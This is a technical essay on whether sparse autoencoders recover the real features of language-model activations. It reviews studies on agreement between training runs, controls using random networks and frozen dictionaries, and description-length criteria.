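If one SAE recovers the features and another misses them on the same data, the data can't be the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a case, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active. An SAE that keeps the k largest latents on each input found nearly all the features in one setting, while three other designs found almost none. Better training or a better design could fix failures like these, but can't help with coloured shapes of equal strength. For those, researchers would need inputs with more varied combinations or strengths, or evidence from outside the layer.

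These experiments all assume that each feature has a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design works only for some arrangements of concepts. For example, an SAE with a fixed number of active latents suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Language models seem to represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, while other concepts lie along a line. An SAE that recovers planted directions well might still divide the circle into arbitrary pieces.

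Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE that fails when the features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the benchmark doesn't show that real models have linear features. But the benchmark reproduces some patterns seen in language models, including the performance gap between SAEs and classifiers trained on labelled data. This is some evidence that real activations resemble the benchmark's data, though data without superposition might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest generating data under rival hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each, which would test this directly.

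## Whether repeated training finds the same directions

If a layer's activations met the uniqueness conditions and training always reached the lowest possible loss, two SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity would learn the same atoms from different random starts. Researchers can check this on a real language model without knowing its features. They have found that SAEs share from about 30% to more than 90% of their latents, depending on the model, the dictionary size and how they measure agreement.

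### Measuring agreement

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their latents first. The simplest method takes each atom in one SAE, finds the atom in the other with the largest cosine, and averages these cosines. This can overstate the agreement, because several atoms can share a partner. If the first SAE has three near-copies of "red" and the second has only one, all three count as found. Even random directions score above zero. In 768 dimensions, the best match for an atom among 32,768 random directions has a cosine of about 0.15.

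The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, so no two atoms share a partner. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) averages the absolute cosines of these pairs. Very different sets of pairs can have the same average. A score of 0.8 could mean that every atom is 37° from its partner, or that 80% of the atoms are identical to their partners and the rest are perpendicular. Taking absolute values also treats opposite atoms as the same, although an SAE with non-negative coefficients uses them to represent different things.

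Many researchers instead count the pairs with a cosine above 0.7. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions essentially never come this close, so the matches aren't due to chance. But this threshold allows angles of up to about 46°. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular, the composed atom "red triangle" has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them. So if one SAE learned "red" and the other learned "red triangle", this test could count them as the same latent.

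Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter test. They match the SAEs twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count alongside the average best match and the fraction of latents above 0.7, which makes its results easier to compare with other work.

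All of these measures depend on where the origin is. If the average activation is far from the origin, atoms near the data all point roughly towards that average, so their cosines are high whatever else they represent. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ran k-means on activations from Pythia-160M, and the average cosine between pairs of cluster centres was 0.36. Subtracting the average activation reduced it to 0.002.

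Nelson and colleagues found on Pythia-160M that similar atoms don't guarantee similar codes either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares codes directly, scoring two latents by the normalised average product of their activations. The score depends on the texts used. For example, latents for "furry" and "four-legged" could score highly on texts about pets, even if their atoms point in quite different directions.

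### Thirty per cent or eighty

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feedforward sublayer in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, shared 30%.

The cosines fell into two groups. Some latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE. The rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, mostly had partners with unrelated meanings. Training more SAEs found counterparts for only some of the orphans. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would fail to reappear in any of eight further runs. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% failed to reappear, so some latents are much less reproducible than others.

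Some orphan latents are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared latents had higher scores on average, but anyone who trained only one SAE would miss some interpretable latents.

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M's residual stream, using 500 million tokens. For SAEs that keep only the k largest latents (TopK SAEs), the average cosine after one-to-one matching was about 0.80. The average was higher for common latents, at 0.96 for the 33 most common in their breakdown and 0.51 for the 127 rarest, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens.

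A language model compared automatically written descriptions of paired latents and rated their similarity out of 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below about 0.11. The cosines therefore seem to reflect how similar the latents are in what they respond to, at least as far as the descriptions capture it.

The table compares these results with two others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly compared dictionaries of different sizes, but Shi and colleagues also report a check in which they trained the same small dictionary twice.

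| Source | Model | Latents | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Atom and encoder cosines both at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Atom and encoder cosines both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of paired atoms | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Best atom cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
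| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 3,072 | Best atom cosine at least 0.7 | 94% |

The 42% and 0.80 results on Pythia-160M differ partly because the first is a share of latents and the second is an average cosine. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if every shared latent had a cosine of 1, the orphans would need to average 0.66 for the overall average to reach 0.80, which is unlikely when most orphans have unrelated partners.

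Paulo and Belrose's SAEs also had twice as many latents and were trained at a different location in the model, and they found that agreement falls as the number of latents grows. Song and colleagues tried several training settings for each type of SAE and kept the ones with the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is closer to the best this type of SAE can do than to a typical result. That is reasonable for a paper arguing that high agreement is possible.

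Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity, but Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M. Brzozowski and Chung do not settle this conflict, but they mention dead latents as one possible cause. Dead latents stay near their random starting directions, so they rarely match between runs. If 30% of latents were dead and all the others matched perfectly, the average cosine over all latents would be only about 0.74. In Song and colleagues' results, the L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents, which pulled down their average.

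Even 30% agreement is far more than we would expect from structureless data. If activations were isotropic, every rotated copy of a dictionary would have the same expected loss, so runs with different random starts would agree only by chance. The agreement is therefore evidence against the strongest version of charge B, that nothing selects the atoms. But the selection might depend on the SAE's loss as well as on the activations.

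### Why two runs disagree

If two runs find different directions, either the uniqueness conditions don't hold or at least one run didn't reach the optimum. We can't tell which from the difference alone.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to training. The loss isn't convex, so it has many local optima, and different starts can end at different ones. Longer training increased agreement in their experiments, which supports this explanation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger effect, with 15% of the labelled latents stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Unfinished training could also explain why rare latents agree less. A latent that is active 2.4 times per million tokens is active only 1,200 times in 500 million, so training has few examples to learn it from.

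But a non-convex loss can also have several different global optima, and then better training wouldn't make the runs agree. Song and colleagues produced this kind of disagreement by training SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data generated from 80 known features. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but their average cosine with each other was only 0.77. The data didn't fully determine how the SAEs used the 80 spare latents. This disagreement is harmless because both runs found nearly all the features.

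SAEs can also disagree because of a feature's shape. Shi and colleagues describe work by Bhalla and colleagues that found weak agreement between individual atoms but stronger agreement within the region a single concept occupies. For example, two SAEs might divide the circle for the days of the week into different arcs, and neither division need be correct.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of something similar on GPT-2. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable atoms differed from run to run but occupied roughly the same subspace in each. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs use different atoms to represent the same information. On their artificial data, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace of a group of features but not the individual features.

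The size of the subspace weakens this evidence. By the paper's measure, the unstable atoms occupy around 60% of the layer's dimensions. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap a lot, since each contains on average 60% of the squared length of a random vector. So the overlap between runs needs to be well above 60% to be informative.

The unstable latents also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted stable latents from one copy of the reconstruction and four times as many unstable latents from another, to allow for the unstable ones being active less often. Deleting the stable latents still did more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface details, such as word fragments and punctuation.

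New SAEs initialized with the most reproducible atoms from several runs explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs after brief training. The unstable atoms therefore don't seem necessary for a good fit, and there are probably many dictionaries with similar losses. However, further training made some of the reproducible atoms less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can still help reconstruction a little.

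### Dictionaries designed to agree

Changing the loss so that fewer dictionaries are optimal can increase agreement between training runs. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs whose latents have a fixed order. At each step, the SAE reconstructs the activations using only the first ℓ latents, with ℓ chosen at random. Early latents take part in nearly every reconstruction, so they tend to encode the information that reduces error most. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with a few nested groups of latents instead of every possible ℓ.

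The idea comes from *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014), which proved that in a simple autoencoder this kind of training gives the same directions as PCA. PCA also shows why reproducibility isn't enough. It finds the same directions on every run, as long as no two have the same variance, but the rule that selects them is what makes them reproducible. In the animal-drawing network, PCA would return the same mixtures of furriness, size and tail length every time.

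Wang and colleagues claim that, if the true dictionary has a large enough spark, the best ordered SAE recovers it exactly, with the atoms ordered by how often they are active. This appears to be false in general, because a large spark doesn't make an unknown dictionary unique. The four-dimensional example with colours and shapes of equal strength showed this. The theorem therefore also needs a condition on the data.

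Even with suitable data, the ordered loss can be lower for the wrong atoms than for the right ones. If two features often occur together and some reconstructions can use only the first feature's atom, tilting that atom slightly towards the second feature lowers the total loss. The same happens in an SAE with too few active latents.

The experiments fit this. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, and trained ten SAEs of each type. The next table gives the average cosines after one-to-one matching.

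| Type of SAE | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the true atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Ordered SAEs came much closer to the true atoms than the others did, but didn't recover them exactly. The SAEs in the first three rows agreed with each other more than with the truth, which is a problem for anyone who uses agreement as a stand-in for correctness. Song and colleagues had found in their own artificial data that agreement between runs worked as a lower bound on agreement with the truth, but that doesn't hold here. In a second test based on Song and colleagues' data, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the best of the other types.

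On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the early atoms of ordered SAEs agreed more between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs. The ordered SAEs' later atoms agreed less, which made their overall agreement lower. The ordered SAEs learned their atoms in a more consistent order, but one-to-one matching ignores order, so a consistent order doesn't make the atoms more likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues also trained two ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M from the same starting weights but with different training texts. The average cosine rose to 0.8, apparently because training had hardly moved the later atoms from their starting directions. Two SAEs can therefore agree simply because they began with the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose suspect this happened when other researchers matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, after learning from Google DeepMind that every SAE in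 the collection those researchers used started from the same random seed.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each atom to lie in the data's convex hull, meaning that it must be a weighted average of points from the data, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In practice the points are cluster centres from k-means, and a relaxed version lets atoms move a short distance outside the hull. Fel and colleagues reported that the constraint made the learned dictionaries more stable.

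Brzozowski and Chung attribute that stability to the starting weights. The runs all used the same cluster centres as their first atoms, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random start on Pythia-160M, the average distance between the dictionaries (one minus the best cosine) fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In this setting, restricting the atoms made the runs converge more slowly.

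Restricting atoms to the convex hull can also rule out the true features. In the coloured shapes example with every strength equal to 1, each input contains one unit of colour and one unit of shape, so any weighted average of the inputs does too. The "red" direction contains no shape, so the strict version of the method can't learn it. The method can instead learn all nine coloured shapes as atoms and reconstruct every input perfectly. If all runs learned these nine atoms, they would agree completely, even if the network used colours and shapes separately.

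### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger SAE dictionary often replaces one latent from a smaller dictionary with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a 2023 example from Bricken and colleagues, a 512-atom dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a 4,096-atom dictionary had three. One responded mostly to digits, one to letters, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. If a layer had one true dictionary, a larger SAE should keep the atoms that a smaller one had found correctly and add others.

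Splitting might reveal finer features that the smaller dictionary had no room for, but it can also happen when no such features exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. The clusters had no finer structure, but splitting them still lowered the loss. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

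Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (not made of smaller features). To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some latents could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. Adding others lowered the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information it lacked. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the latents of this second kind lowered the squared error by about 10%.

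This shows that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, as the superposition hypothesis predicts if the layer has more features than the SAE has latents. It isn't evidence against the existence of a larger, complete dictionary.

To test whether the atoms of a large SAE are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on them, which they call a meta-SAE. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 atoms, Shi and colleagues report that a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained 55% of the atoms' variance, using about four latents per atom. Many of the atoms therefore look like combinations of more basic directions, and often of latents that a smaller SAE had found.

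This decomposition isn't trivial. By the union bound, a dictionary with 2,304 atoms and four active at a time could explain only about 8% of a typical isotropic vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Training a meta-SAE on such vectors could raise that figure somewhat, but nowhere near 55%. The atoms of a large SAE clearly share a lot of structure.

But charge B applies to the meta-SAE as well. A meta-SAE with six latents, trained on the nine coloured shapes, could split them into three colours and three shapes. Colour and shape have equal strengths in all nine atoms, though, so adding a vector to every colour direction and subtracting it from every shape direction would fit the data just as well. A meta-SAE can therefore show that an atom is divisible without showing what its parts are. Nor does it show whether the network uses the parts or the whole. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't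 find canonical units, and suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

Small dictionaries generally agree better between runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that, for an SAE with 15 latents, an average of 93% of the latents matched between pairs of runs. But the layer has far more than 15 dimensions, so the dictionary isn't overcomplete and this agreement isn't evidence for superposition. Small dictionaries may also agree because a few directions account for much of the variance. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 80 latents for 800 equally common artificial features, the runs agreed at only 0.60, since no small group of features stood out.

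If a layer did have a true dictionary of a particular size, we might expect agreement to rise as SAEs approached that size. So far, Paulo and Belrose have instead found that agreement falls steadily as they add latents. But larger SAEs are harder to train and have more rare latents, so a true dictionary could still exist at a size where current training methods don't find it reliably.

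## Controls with random networks and random directions

When two SAEs agree, they have found something in the activations, but the network may not have learned it. The agreement could come from structure in the text, or from SAE training, which favours some dictionaries over others whatever the network does. Researchers have tested both explanations by leaving either the network or parts of the SAE untrained. If charge A, that some sparse decomposition always exists, explains SAEs' performance, their scores should hardly change in these tests.

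### Networks with random weights

One participant in the LessWrong debate and two collaborators trained SAEs on the feedforward sublayers of Pythia-70M, then gave the model random weights and trained SAEs again. Most latents from the random network were active on more than 10% of tokens, with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones each responded to a single token. They also kept the learned embeddings (the vectors the model assigns to tokens) and randomised everything else. Some latents then responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making", but the latents from the trained network still looked much better.

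The team judged these latents by eye. Another commenter reported that automated interpretability scores were similar with and without random weights, possibly because single-token latents are easy to describe. The commenter also recalled that dictionaries from the trained and the random network had an average best-match cosine similarity below 0.3, compared with more than 0.95 for two dictionaries from the trained network. That comparison is weak evidence because new random weights move every piece of information to a new direction, so the atoms would differ even if the latents responded to the same texts.

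Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, with 32 latents active on each token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. They scored the interpretability of 100 latents per SAE by how well a language model's descriptions predicted which tokens activated them. The table summarises the results for the larger models.

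| Network | Token embeddings | Other weights | Interpretability score | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High | Rises with depth |
| Partly random | Learned | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
| Fully random | Random | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
| Noise control | New noise at every occurrence | Learned | Near chance | High at every depth |

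The random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. Heap and colleagues got broadly similar results with Pythia's actual weights from before training. The variance explained was also closer to the trained network's than to the noise control's.

On Pythia-70M, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits the informal experiment and an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which, according to Heap and colleagues, automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the Pythia models grew. One possible reason is that the SAEs grew too. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAE on the smallest model had 32,768 latents, while the SAE on the largest had 262,144, enough for several per token. But varying the dictionary on Pythia-160M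 from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents didn't change how the networks ranked, so dictionary size is probably not the whole explanation.

The last column of the table does distinguish trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated a latent most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy −Σ pₜ log pₜ is zero if the latent responds to only one token and grows as its activation spreads over more. It rose with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. One latent from a fully random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

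The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Random networks lack latents that have both high entropy and a good description. Even in those latents, entropy measures how varied the tokens are, which is only a rough proxy for how abstract the latent's meaning is.

### Why random networks look sparse

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the input is already sparse and a random network preserves this. If x = Dz + e, multiplying x by a weight matrix W gives

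Wx = (WD)z + We.

Multiplying by the random matrix W changes the dictionary from D to WD but leaves the code z unchanged, so any sparse structure in the input is also present in the output.

At the input of Pythia-70M, each activation vector is one of about 50,000 token embeddings in 512 dimensions, so a dictionary with one atom per token reconstructs it exactly with a single active latent. This dictionary has one atom per distinct data point, which is practical because the same points keep recurring. The residual stream carries the embedding forward, and random layers add to it without erasing it.

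In a loose sense, an untrained transformer already has superposition. Each feature is the presence of a particular token, so there are more features than dimensions, and only one is active at a time. An SAE that finds these features describes the activations correctly. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might interpret a random network faithfully, since preserving the input is a simple kind of computation.

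Heap and colleagues' second explanation is that random networks create apparent sparsity. They generated sparse data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed much less activity to explain a given share of the variance in the sparse data than in the Gaussian data. Passing both data sets through a small random network made this difference much smaller and made the Gaussian data easier to fit sparsely. GloVe word vectors also became easier to fit, though that test used only one random seed. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

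These results support a limited form of charge A. SAEs can produce sparse, describable latents from a network that has learned nothing, so such latents are not evidence of learned features. But the full charge covers any set of vectors, and latents from the noise control were almost impossible to describe. The results also support charge C, because a latent for "Stark" is evidence about the text passing through the network, not about what training added.

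Random networks do much worse when a property isn't visible in a single token. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained on lists of chess moves, which have to work out the position of the pieces from the whole game so far. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well individual latents identified properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for a random network. When the researchers used high-precision latents to reconstruct the board in new games, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

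Even in chess, some scores reflect surface information. A linear classifier on a random network's activations reached 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number. In an early layer of the trained network, SAEs scored 0.52 on board reconstruction, but this fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces still on their starting squares. The remaining gap in later layers is good evidence that SAEs can find something a network has learned. It is less clear how to build an equally strict test for ordinary text, where nobody has a complete list of what the model should have learned.

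### Variance explained without the features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and removed learning from the SAE instead. They first used artificial data to check whether an SAE that explains a high share of the variance must have found the true features. The data had 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and all the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct average number active. TopK SAEs found nearly all the features, while three other designs found almost none.

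When every feature was equally common, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance, which Korznikov and colleagues say researchers would normally regard as reasonably strong reconstruction. One of these designs, BatchTopK, fixes the number of active latents across a batch instead of on each input. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8.

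In this setting, though, 67% is a poor score. The sum of 20 random directions in 100 dimensions is close to isotropic Gaussian data, and keeping its 20 largest coordinates explains about 65% of the variance. A dictionary of the 100 coordinate axes and their opposites would therefore do almost as well as the failed SAEs. The counting limit for isotropic data is about 97% at this size and sparsity, so it rules out very little. Charge A is nearly true here because the number of active latents is a fifth of the number of dimensions.

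In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged over more than four orders of magnitude. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. These recovery rates count every feature equally, but with the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for more than 98%. An SAE that misses the rest loses little accuracy, which explains why SAEs fail to learn rare features in training but is a problem for anyone looking for those features.

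The test confirms that variance explained isn't enough to validate a dictionary. It gives less support to charge B, since TopK's success in the first version shows that the other designs failed because of their training, not the data.

### Random and nearly frozen atoms

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

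- Frozen decoder: the atoms are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions are random and never change, while the atoms and activation thresholds learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can learn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active on average. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latents between prompts, for instance to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping its answer that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of the rate at which the intended fact changes and the rate at which other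 facts stay the same.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection, one latent | Concept detection, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures aren't enough to show that features are meaningful.

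"Match" overstates the results in the table as a whole, because the comparison takes the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder comes close on single-latent detection but leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE. In the paper's significance tests across models and layers, trained SAEs did better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of a tie.

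The editing scores should also be measured from a baseline of about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing gets that score by leaving all other facts alone while failing to make the intended change. Relative to this baseline, the frozen decoder achieves only a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement. At the other two sites, a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. As Shi and colleagues point out, only the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B is therefore informative.

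### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen SAE is the only baseline that equals the trained one on editing, but training can still move its atoms substantially away from their random starting directions. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to the start. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore give an atom a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, which is about 30 times the typical value for random directions.

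Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that an arbitrary feature lies within reach of one of these atoms is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct for an exact match, but an SAE may not need one. They also tried stricter limits, and at a cosine of 0.95 variance explained fell to 0.691 and editing to 0.681, with detection at 0.637. Even at that limit, an atom can have a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen feature, so these results don't show that random atoms are enough.

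Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should be active. Interpretability and concept detection depend on when latents are active and hardly at all on the atoms' directions. Shi and colleagues similarly note that any unfrozen parts are still trained. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for these two measures, and it does worse on both. It still reaches 0.638 on detection, probably because the test can pick the best of tens of thousands of random latents for each concept.

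One reply to all these controls is that the measures are poor and the SAEs may be fine. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. A result from Heap and colleagues supports this reading. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones, yet their interpretability scores were about the same. A measure this insensitive can't show whether an SAE learned good features or nothing at all.

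There is also some evidence of a real failure. After 5% of the training steps, most of one SAE's atoms had barely moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Much of an SAE's reconstruction may therefore come from using nearly random atoms well. TopK did no better relative to its baselines on real activations, despite its success on the artificial data. But SAEs with trained atoms explained much more variance than those with fully frozen atoms, so the learned directions do fit something in the activations.

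I'd expect a stricter causal test to separate the SAEs more clearly, and one has.

Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues on a task where GPT-2 small has to name the right person at the end of a sentence. Makelov and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by editing only a few SAE latents, and an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

The frozen baselines therefore support charge B only as a claim about evaluation. Several quite different dictionaries can get similar scores for interpretability and concept detection, so we can't use those scores to choose between them. The baselines don't support the claim that all dictionaries fit the activations equally well.

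### Random data with the same covariance

The strictest control for charge A would keep the SAE intact and replace the activations with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. No one appears to have published this experiment with a language model's activations.

Existing comparisons use simpler noise. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, fitted sparse codes to the token embeddings of several small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They divided the usual loss by λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, times the average largest coefficient. This ratio equals the number of active features if reconstruction is perfect and all active features are equally strong. It was much lower for the embeddings than for samples from a standard Gaussian, which they take as evidence of sparse features.

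However, a standard Gaussian is isotropic, and covariance alone can make data much easier to fit. For example, if the variance along the i-th of 768 principal directions is proportional to 1/i, the first 32 directions contain 56% of the total variance. The test of Deng and colleagues also becomes less reliable when features greatly outnumber dimensions, which is when superposition is strongest, because sums of many overlapping features start to look Gaussian.

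Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of their Gaussian controls to the data, but not the covariance. Korznikov and colleagues used the covariance of real activations to draw random atoms, not to generate data. With a frozen decoder, this raised the variance explained from 0.430 to 0.570. The gain came from information about the dominant directions alone, which suggests that a covariance-matched control would be much harder to beat than isotropic noise.

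Random data can also differ from activations in ways unrelated to whether features exist. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that sums of about 100 random vectors, from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions, behaved differently from artificial data built with a real SAE's atoms, even without added noise. The paper cites other work that had to match both the sparsity of SAE latents and the cosines between them to imitate real activations. A fair control therefore has to match more than the number of dimensions and active features.

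If SAEs of the same size and sparsity explained covariance-matched noise as well as real activations, their reconstruction scores would provide no evidence for sparse features. If they explained the real activations better, the difference would have to come from structure beyond the mean and covariance. That structure could be features that add together, or it could be clusters, which k-means fits without summing features.

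## Choosing among decompositions by what the network does

The atoms of an SAE's dictionary might not be the variables the network computes with (charge C), even if SAEs explained real activations better than they explain covariance-matched noise and a theorem showed that the dictionary was unique. Suppose two networks produce exactly the same activation vectors at one layer, but later layers read colour and shape separately in the first network and respond to each of the nine coloured shapes as a unit in the second. A method that uses only the activation vectors must return the same dictionary for both networks, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

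### Counting bits

One proposal keeps to the activations but replaces sparsity with a fuller measure of simplicity. The description length of a decomposition is the number of bits it takes to send someone the activation vectors by means of it, counting the dictionary, the codes and the remaining error. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest choosing the SAE with the shortest description. If k of the m latents are active and each coefficient takes B bits, a code takes at most

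k(B + log₂ m)

bits, because naming one latent out of m takes log₂ m bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per coefficient, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376.

Ayonrinde and colleagues give a description length of 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one atom per data point, which looks like a slip. They allow an atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so identifying an atom takes 1,999 bits. Their formula adds 7 bits for the coefficient, which gives 2,006 bits, but the published figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7.

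No data set contains every possible sequence, though. If a dictionary has one atom for each of 8 billion vectors, identifying an atom takes only 33 bits, so the code is much shorter than the SAE's. The comparison therefore penalises memorising only if it counts the bits needed to store the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these out because they become negligible per vector as the data set grows. That is true for a dictionary of fixed size, but not for one that gains an atom with every vector. The table includes the dictionary's length for 8 billion vectors, at 7 bits per number.

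| Method | Code, bits per vector | Dictionary, bits per vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 0.02 | 1,405 |
| One atom per vector | 40 | 5,376 | 5,416 |

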